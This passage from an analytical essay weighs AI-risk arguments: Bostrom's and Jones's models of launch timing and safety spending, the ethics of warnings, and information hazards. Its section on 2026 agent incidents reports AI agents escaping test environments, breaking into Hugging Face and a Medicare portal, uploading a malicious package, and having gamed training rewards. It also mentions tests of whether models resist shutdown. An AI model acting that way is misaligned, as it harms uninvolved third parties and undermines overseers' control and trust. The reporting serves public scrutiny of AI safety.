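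Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the second view and reaches conclusions that may surprise readers of his 2002 paper. Superintelligence is his word for AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might end ageing and disease. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long they would last if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

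(1 − chance of ruin) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of ruin below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the delays that would give existing people the most years of life:

| Safety research cuts the risk each year by | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
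|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting gains nothing when safety research makes no progress, and a short wait captures most of the benefit when progress is rapid, so the longest delays come with moderate progress. The results also change if people care less about distant years. With a discount of 3% a year, a 50% risk and no progress in safety, the best choice switches from launching at once to never launching.

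The case for haste depends heavily on the medical assumption. Pinker's argument that knowledge has to wait for slow experiments applies to the benefits of AI as much as to its dangers. If trials of new treatments still take years, fewer people now alive will gain centuries of life. The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years of life by assuming that 2.5% of them die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, roughly a third as many, though the rate would rise as today's people got older.

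In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that finding the best date all things considered would require weighing factors he left out, including the effect on existential risk itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects, saying in *Full Speed Ahead* that he finds the paper's support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

People might also lose less from a delay than these models suggest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a proposal for a slowdown meant to spread the technology's power widely and keep every step reversible. The economy would still roughly double each year under this plan, so people would give up little of the material benefit by waiting.

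### Jones's models

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out what standard economics implies about the same choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly growth > yearly risk × value of a year of life

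American officials' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about 6 times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 6 times 1%, or 6%, and society should carry on. If the risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 12% and society should stop at once.

In the first case, people should not carry on for ever. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises. They should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists express as a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones finds:

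| γ | Years of use | Consumption rises to | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Two people could agree that the yearly risk is 1%, yet one might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction while the other refuses anything above one in fifty, depending on how much each values being rich. Jones says the yearly risks are "completely made up" and intends the model to show which assumptions matter.

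He found one important exception. If AI also cures diseases, even cautious people should accept large risks, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra television sets do. With γ at 3, people would accept a risk of about 25% to halve death rates. This is also why Bostrom's figures are so high.

People in Jones's model don't learn from experience. The yearly risk stays constant, and society decides when to stop taking it. If people could reduce the risk by using the machine, as Wildavsky expected, they would have more reason to start and to continue, but they would have less if the machine became more dangerous as it improved.

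In a second paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supposes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks what they should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones assumes that:

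- there is a 1% chance of extinction, which people face once, after ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of this risk;
- an amount equal to a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part;
- the lives of future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output on reducing the risk in each of the ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, it should spend 8.3%. When Jones varied the inputs at random, the best figure averaged above 8% and was at least 1% in most cases. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) estimates that 1% of output is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

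These results depend on a far lower risk than Alexander estimates. With Jones's other figures unchanged, spending is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 0.24%. Someone who agrees with Pinker that the danger is imaginary can put the risk below that and spend nothing, but would need to be very confident. The weak point is the assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. Nobody knows whether spending a year's output would remove half of the removable risk or hardly any of it, and Jones agrees that doing nothing would be justified if the risk were small and spending ineffective.

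### The agent incidents of 2026

Pinker's statistics come from industries that already had a culture of safety. In 2026, agents at four AI companies got into real systems during training or tests, which made it possible to see whether AI companies had such a culture.

In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents had sometimes cheated unnoticed during training and been rewarded for it. The journal adds that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

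A few weeks earlier, on 18 June, another OpenAI agent had gained access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Korman reports in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, by writing to Medicare's public email address. The government said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal health records.

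Anthropic described four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In August, CNN reported a similar case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, *The Indian Express* reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had done much the same.

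There is a reasonable case that feedback worked here as Wildavsky would have wanted, with people learning from faults that did little harm. Breakthrough Journal compares the incidents to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. All the well-known cases involved models in training or under test, and the journal finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products released with reasonable safeguards. People found the faults, published them and acted on them. According to Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, OpenAI announced in September that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. Several companies reported the same kind of fault within about three months, perhaps because the first disclosures led others to check their own systems.

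But a test pilot agrees to the danger and usually flies over the sea or empty land. Hugging Face and Medicare did not agree to take part in anybody's test, and this is the unfairness Short complained of. The incidents also blurred the line between testing and deployment. In 2026 Bostrom advised reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing before using it widely, because he thinks researchers will learn most once they can study the real system under controlled conditions. That plan, like my example of ten harmless trials, depends on how good the containment is.

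Korman blames the people who warn of extinction for the poor containment. He argues that because they believe a superintelligent machine would get past any security measure, they rely entirely on giving it the right goals and neglect ordinary cybersecurity. He is right that ordinary security would have prevented much of what happened. But if the companies can't contain agents that use familiar hacking tricks, that is hardly a reason to be calm about more capable ones. A person can also want both better containment and better alignment.

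The reporting was worse than the security. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only from Hugging Face. It let METR, an organisation that studies such incidents, investigate, but Singal writes that the company limited METR's access to a surprising degree for so serious an incident. When an airliner crashes, government investigators take charge of the wreckage, and the airline can't decide how much of it they see. The 95% fall that Pinker cites came from industries that had acquired such arrangements, usually after many deaths, and he now says himself that AI companies need independent oversight.

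Slow reporting can greatly increase the risk of accidents. In the worked example, engineers learned from each deployment before making the next one. If the company instead deploys three systems at each level of risk because the lessons take that long to arrive, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.5 to 1.5 when people can recover from them. When the first accident is final, the chance of ruin rises from 40% to 79%. Wiener feared that machines would act faster than people could learn what they were doing. However, the 84-day wait to hear about Medicare was not caused by the agent's speed or cleverness, and companies can report faults more quickly without first settling how dangerous AI is.

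## Whether warnings silence open inquiry or belong to it

Within a few years of the start of AI research, people were complaining that gloomy talk was holding it back. In *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the American research institute RAND, wrote that negative attitudes were inhibiting work on machine intelligence, and he hoped to improve the climate for it. He suggested treating intelligence as a matter of degree, so that people could compare machines with humans without first deciding whether machines think.

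Armer's complaint resembles Pinker's claim that voicing these fears does harm, though Armer worried about research and Pinker mainly about panic. Armer's complaint is hard to check, because an attitude can discourage a student or a sponsor without leaving any record. But in 1963 the Pentagon's research agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about $2 million for a computing project that included AI, so if hostility was keeping money from the field, it didn't do so for long.

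### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, whose advice against speech recognition Pinker remembered from graduate school, worked on computers at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and it disturbed him how much people read into it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers should not do certain things even if they can. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to a short argument:

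1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe all of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of people and sympathy for them.

Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to renounce some projects. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes Weizenbaum's two tests. One rules out work whose "very contemplation" should disgust a civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The other rules out work, such as speech recognition, with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Weizenbaum conceded that these judgements had moral force only for himself.

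John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review that Physics Today (1977) printed. He objected that Weizenbaum thought it immoral to adopt certain hypotheses even tentatively because they were "obscene", whether or not they were dangerous. Unlike danger, obscenity can't be tested for, and in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. He also feared that if people came to think the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's work on computer therapy rested on an obscenity, many would start wondering how to prevent it. McCarthy believed that a movement was already seeking "power of approval over scientific work" and that Weizenbaum was helping it.

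In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) gave reasons that go beyond disgust. He thought patients treated by a machine therapist would come to see themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would do the culture too much harm even if the patients felt better. He pointed out that a lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. On speech recognition, he wrote that its chief sponsor, the Defense Department, saw the project as a long step toward an automated battlefield, and that governments would use it for snooping. *The New York Times* had reported in 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. Weizenbaum concluded that the agency left telephone calls alone only because its computers could not yet recognize speech.

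He was not asking anyone to ban his opponents' opinions. Some of their views were dangerous, he wrote, and "should be discussed, not suppressed".

Weizenbaum's forecast about snooping was better than Pinker's anecdote suggests. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency was turning phone calls into searchable text. But Weizenbaum was wrong to think that speech recognition had hardly any other use. McCarthy thought work on computer therapy was premature, but he asked what could be immoral about it if researchers tested for benefits and side effects as they do in medicine. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published such a trial with 210 adults, in which people who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial couldn't measure what Weizenbaum feared most, a gradual change in how a whole culture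 thinks of people, but without such research nobody would know about the benefit.

Buchanan found a worse fault in Weizenbaum's book. Writing about genetic engineering, Weizenbaum had asked why scientists should have to explain a decision to stop their research. Buchanan answered that unless scientists give their reasons for halting or continuing research, the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions. He also pointed out that almost any interesting research has unforeseeable side effects, so Weizenbaum's second test would forbid far too much.

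The quarrel did little harm to inquiry. McCarthy offered to debate Weizenbaum at MIT, and Stanford planned to publish three of the reviews together and invited Weizenbaum to comment. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in an email that one reviewer, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, seemed to have revised his text partly in response to Weizenbaum's objections, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his. In *Book-review complaint*, the physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977) protested to *Physics Today* that asking McCarthy to review a book that criticised him was "letting the wolf tend the sheep". He added that AI researchers had built a closed system that no fact could disprove, a charge their successors now make against people who warn about AI.

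### Stigma on research

A warning can do harm if the fear it raises holds back a useful technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began closing its nuclear reactors early. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha later estimated that the fossil fuels burned in their place killed about 1,100 more people a year, mostly through air pollution.

AI has had no comparable loss. British AI researchers lost much of their funding after 1973, but that was because the mathematician James Lighthill reported that the field's results were disappointing, so exaggerated promises hurt the field more than fear did. For a long time, researchers who worried about losing control of AI risked more ridicule than those who didn't. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

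### Fatalism

Pinker complained in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who come to believe disaster is certain may stop trying to prevent it. A survey of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, published by Randle and Eckersley in 2015, gives this some support. About a quarter put the chance that humanity would be wiped out in the next hundred years at 50% or more. About half agreed that the future looked so grim that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. But almost 80% also agreed that people needed to change their way of life to make a better world, so many of the gloomy respondents had not given up. We also can't tell from a survey taken at one time whether warnings made anyone gloomy.

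The evidence is clearer from experiments on other subjects, such as health. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 people, from studies of messages meant to frighten people into action. On average, the messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect that puts the average recipient ahead of about 61% of those who didn't receive the message. The effect was larger when the message included something people could do about the danger, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired.

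It's uncertain how far this applies to AI, because one person can get vaccinated but can't stop a company from training a model. A warning that "it will happen whatever we do" probably deserves Pinker's criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a very frightening title, but the title is conditional, and they advise against building superhuman AI.

### Crying wolf

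There is good evidence that false alarms can kill. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false. In 2009 the economists Simmons and Sutter compared places with higher and lower rates of recent false alarms. They estimated that a tornado kills between 12% and 29% more people where the rate is one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people take shelter.

A tornado warning is wrong or right within the hour, and forecasters issue thousands of them. The corresponding test for AI is much weaker. Suppose one expert says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, another says 0.1%, and a listener finds them equally credible. If the ten years pass safely, the listener's confidence in the worried expert should fall only from 50% to

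0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

Both experts expected to survive, so their survival is only weak evidence about which of them was right. The listener may still decide that the worried expert cried wolf, as people do with tornado warnings. People who warn that disaster may come by a certain date, such as the end of the decade, therefore risk the credibility of everyone who warns after them, even if they were honest about the odds.

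### Distraction from present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of extinction is "highly convenient" for companies that want people to forget the harm they already do. She found it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX started calling for a slowdown in September, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

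The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether people are distracted in this way in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 American and British participants, and registered their plans in advance to guard against choosing an analysis to fit the results. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others about its present effects on society, and others about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

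The headlines about catastrophe made respondents more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A minister who can bring forward only one bill may still have to choose between addressing extinction and addressing surveillance.

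Campaigners against existential risk have long had the reverse fear, that public concerns such as job losses would push extinction out of any new legislation, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* in the newsletter Transformer. The article argues that these concerns could instead win them allies, and cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse opinion of AI than of ICE, the unpopular immigration enforcement agency.

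### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier that year he had published essays online about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. Over about two years he had reportedly posted 34 messages on the forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

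PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Liron Shapira, a member who hosts the programme *Doomed Debates*, remembers that when the man hinted in the forum that he might take matters into his own hands, other members told him that this was not what they did. People further from the cause were less restrained. Transformer quotes Instagram users offering to pay the attacker's bail. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next 48 hours, but they reportedly had no connection with the attacker.

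This is the most serious of the alleged harms, and the case fits it well. If he believed that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, burning down one house could seem to him the lesser evil. The same reasoning could justify nearly anything, which is a good reason to distrust it. But we can't infer from one attack how often such warnings lead to violence, and most people who accept them have not attacked anyone.

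Afterwards, people argued about who else was to blame. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should agree by treaty to stop large training runs and be willing to launch airstrikes on data centres that broke it. Critics, including the investor Marc Andreessen, took this as a call for violence. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty, and that governments should respond to violations of this one with heavy measures, including force if necessary. His guest Steven Balik thought that anyone who mentions airstrikes is stirring people up.

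Mill addressed this kind of problem in *On Liberty*. He argued that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Yudkowsky's article, which asked governments to act, falls on the permitted side of this line, but a list of executives' home addresses does not. The internet makes the line harder to draw than it was in 1859, because an article can reach an agitated reader at any hour, and its author can't know whether that reader is outside a potential target's home.

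Transformer suggests that the attack was partly a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn anxiety into political action. If so, the remedy would be more public argument and more ways for ordinary people to affect the outcome. This may be too hopeful, because someone convinced that only days remain might not wait for a movement.

### Warnings as dissent

Jaan Tallinn, who helped program Skype, grew up in Soviet Estonia. In "Dissident Messages", his chapter of *Possible Minds*, he likened warnings about AI to the speech of dissidents there, who said aloud what others found it safer not to say. He warned that continued progress in AI could start a runaway process that would probably kill everyone, and noted that Wiener and the computing pioneer Alan Turing had been uneasy long before.

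Comparing people who warn about AI to Soviet dissidents flatters them. In 1979, 45 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed an appeal asking Moscow to publish the secret terms of its 1939 pact with Hitler, and Soviet courts later sent several of them to labour camps. AI's critics, by contrast, publish bestsellers and address parliaments. Being a dissident also doesn't make someone right. The signatories were referring to documents that existed, as Moscow admitted in 1989, whereas warnings about AI are predictions that no existing record can confirm.

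Warning about AI has sometimes taken courage for people inside the companies that build it. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. In this case, the threat to open inquiry came from the company rather than from the people giving warnings.

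Pinker's own premise that ideas are causes also supports Tallinn, because it makes warnings causes too. The frightening idea that leads one official to collect phone records may lead another to demand a working off-switch. Wiener's account of feedback strengthens the case, because if a mistake would be final, people can learn of the danger in time only from forecasts or reports of smaller failures. Someone who wants an open society to control its technology has to want warnings, including some that turn out to be wrong.

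### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning can look foolish afterwards if people heed it and prevent the harm. The sociologist Robert Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy", and Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

The Y2K repairs are the usual example of a warning that is hard to judge afterwards because people acted on it. To save memory, programmers had stored 1985 as 85. A program working out the age of a loan made that year would get 99 − 85 = 14 years in 1999, but 00 − 85 = −85 in 2000. The Canadian engineer Peter de Jager raised the alarm in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000", companies rewrote their programs, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. That doesn't show whether he was right, since he would have expected it if the repairs worked, and sceptics expected it anyway.

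Engineers could test the Y2K warning by setting a computer's clock forward to see whether it failed. Some systems that nobody had repaired did fail. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Italy did little until late and had few problems, which suggests that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, although Italy also benefited from software that others had already corrected. The danger was real, but "doomsday" was probably the wrong word for it.

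Engineers can set a computer's clock forward to see how it will handle a future date. The nearest equivalent for AI is to put a model in an artificial situation and see whether it cheats or resists being switched off, but researchers can't be sure that a stronger model will behave the same way.

Warnings can also help bring about what they warn of. Transformer reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, and the race between companies to build superintelligent machines is now one of the main things that worry people. The usual complaints leave out this harm, which may be the largest. It is also the most awkward for Tallinn, because it came from people who took the message seriously.

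### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing toward a superintelligence that could improve itself. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Coxon appeared on American public television, and the company heads Lennard criticised joined in within days.

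Philip Ball's objections in Prospect were mostly about how people received the warning. He found it strange that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political scramble when Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had been saying the same for years. Journalists assumed that the technology's makers must know best, and hardly asked where their beliefs came from. The *Newsnight* presenter responded to Hinton's answer with only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate and had come to believe its own myth that only men of special genius could make something so dangerous. He wanted people to dispute this framing more than the probabilities.

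Ball is right about the interview. The obvious next question was how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, and an audience that doesn't hear the reasons can only believe or disbelieve the figure. But where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true, and the myth of genius can't explain why Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, believes it too. A warning's age doesn't count against it either.

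Coxon's two claims should also be considered separately. An employee is well placed to judge whether a company is behaving recklessly, and outsiders can check this against the incidents of that summer. Pinker himself conceded the recklessness within weeks. But an employee is no better placed than outsiders to judge whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, because that depends on discoveries and decisions that nobody at Anthropic has seen. Much of the coverage treated Coxon's authority on the first claim as authority on the second.

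The episode seems to have encouraged inquiry rather than silenced it. Within a month, Bertram, Lennard, Ball and Pinker had all published various doubts, Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate, and nobody had lost the right to disagree. It was still a poor way to start a discussion, because the number and the alarm came before the arguments.

### Telling the two kinds of warning apart

These cases suggest some questions to ask of a warning.

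- Does the speaker give reasons that an opponent can examine? Weizenbaum did for speech recognition and refused to for genetic engineering.
- Does the speaker say what would count against the warning? Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't. If a colleague brings biscuits to the office, they say, it could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.
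- Does the speaker disclose what they stand to gain and which evidence only they can see? This applies to optimists as well. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company whose critics, they write, say that its work will destroy the world.
- Does the warning concern something people do, or does it condemn a hypothesis and anyone who entertains it? McCarthy's graduate student could find out whether an experiment was dangerous but not whether it was "obscene".
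- Does it leave people something to do in public, which they could reverse if the warning proved wrong? A person who hears only that everyone will die has a choice between despair and taking matters into their own hands.

The question about evidence is the hardest to apply fairly. Barnett and his co-authors say that a theory of how AI is trained should make predictions about present systems, as Popper would have asked. One reader answered that some dangers may not appear until systems are much more capable, so a logical argument has to be enough. Both have a point, because a logical argument can justify looking for a danger and preparing for it, but it can't show when the danger will arrive or how likely it is. Barnett and colleagues accept that the most plausible risks are ones with precedents in existing systems, such as models that game the measure of their success. The agents of summer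 2026 had done this and been rewarded for it, so both sides can examine the same evidence on that risk.

McCarthy's worry still holds in one respect. If a warning persuades people to stop building an AI system, they don't learn what it would have done, because building the system is a large part of the experiment. Mill allowed people to act on a disputed belief as long as others remained free to contradict it, and a laboratory that may argue for a project but not carry it out has only part of that freedom. People who call for a halt can reduce this loss by saying what they would need to learn before work resumed, who would decide, and which smaller experiments could continue.

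## When publishing knowledge is dangerous

People who warn of a danger usually have to describe it, and sometimes the description is enough to help someone who wants to cause it. In 2011 Bostrom called this problem an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises from spreading true information that causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Mill's argument that a silenced opinion may be true doesn't help here, because a recipe for nerve gas is dangerous only if it is correct.

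Bostrom distinguished several ways information can be hazardous. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can save an attacker years of work. Just knowing that something is possible can be almost as useful, which is why Wiener thought the only secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Even published facts become more dangerous when somebody points out which ones matter, so a public dispute about suppressing a paper may help an attacker more than the paper itself.

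Bostrom did not conclude that people should generally withhold hazardous information. A chemistry textbook is a slight information hazard because it could help a poisoner, but a society that suppressed all such material would run out of chemists long before it prevented poisonings.

### Attackers and defenders

A published finding is available both to people who might misuse it and to people who might protect others against that misuse. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) which group gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Defenders gain a lot if the finding shows them how to protect people and they can do so quickly, but almost nothing if no defence exists.

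Speed matters a great deal. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering a certain weakness for themselves. It might be a software flaw that the maker can repair in three months, or it might be something that nobody can remedy for years. Over the next two years, attackers would on average be able to exploit it for this many months:

| What the finder does | Repair takes three months | No remedy for years |
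|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 3 | 24 |
| Tells only those who could repair it | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Tells nobody | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Telling the maker privately is by far the best choice for the software flaw, and silence is the worst. Publishing the weakness that has no fix more than doubles the time attackers have to do damage.

Computer security researchers' customs for publishing flaws assume that makers can repair them. Researchers usually tell the maker first and publish after a deadline, normally 90 days at Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero. Without the prospect of publicity, a maker may never fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers were borrowing these customs, and warned that publication might not favour defenders in AI as it often does in software.

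Even a fix protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released one for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers that lacked the fix, many of them in British hospitals.

Defending people against a germ takes time. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, Moderna designed a vaccine within days, but regulators did not authorise one until December, after about 1.5 million people had died. Publishing the genome was clearly right, because the virus was already spreading and only the defenders needed the sequence.

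The balance changes when researchers create the danger themselves. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out the methods, then reversed its advice the following year, and the journals printed both papers. Supporters argued that health officials could now watch for the same mutations in wild birds. That is a real benefit, but a hostile laboratory could start work as soon as it read the paper, and nobody could immunize the world's population that quickly.

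### Szilard's pact and Bohr's letter

Early in 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris proposing that physicists keep such results out of the journals, where Hitler's scientists would read them. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard in New York, disliked the idea but agreed to hold their papers back. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, and in April reported that each split released three or four neutrons. Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German War Office that a new explosive might be possible.

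Szilard needed everyone to agree not to publish, so one refusal was enough to defeat him. If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg later named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Even if all ten groups mean well, the one that publishes is likely to be the one that most underrates the danger.

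Withholding worked better once the war had begun and American physicists agreed on its purpose. From 1940 a committee screened their papers. At Szilard's urging, they also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite himself, got a discouraging result, and his colleagues relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project, which had many other problems. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

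The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought countries should respond to the atomic bomb with more openness. In 1944 he tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone used the weapon, but they decided to have him watched. On 9 June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations asking for "an open world", in which information and people would cross borders freely. He reasoned that countries arm partly because secrecy leads them to assume the worst about their rivals.

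Bohr mainly wanted states to be open about what they were doing, which does not require publishing instructions for a bomb. People can learn that a country is enriching uranium without learning how. His proposal failed, and the Korean War began 16 days after he made it. Openness exposes a country to rivals that stay closed, and Stalin had no intention of opening the Soviet Union. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later put a modest version of the idea into practice by checking countries' nuclear material without revealing weapon designs.

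### Asilomar and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice stopped experiments because they might be dangerous, and both times they explained their concerns publicly. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk. Experiments judged harmless could go ahead on an ordinary lab bench, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and researchers were not to do the most dangerous ones. The American government turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them as scientists gained experience.

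The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA came close to Popper's piecemeal engineering, with small steps and rules that people could loosen. But the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and most of those deciding were scientists who wanted to do the work. Citizens had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council held up a Harvard laboratory in 1976 until a board of residents had studied the plans. The board approved it with extra conditions. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly expanding a huge biological weapons programme, so agreement at an open meeting did not bind everyone whose work could be dangerous.

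The current case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

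In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror cells in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward making such cells themselves. The group thought this was at least a decade away. It asked researchers not to attempt it, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

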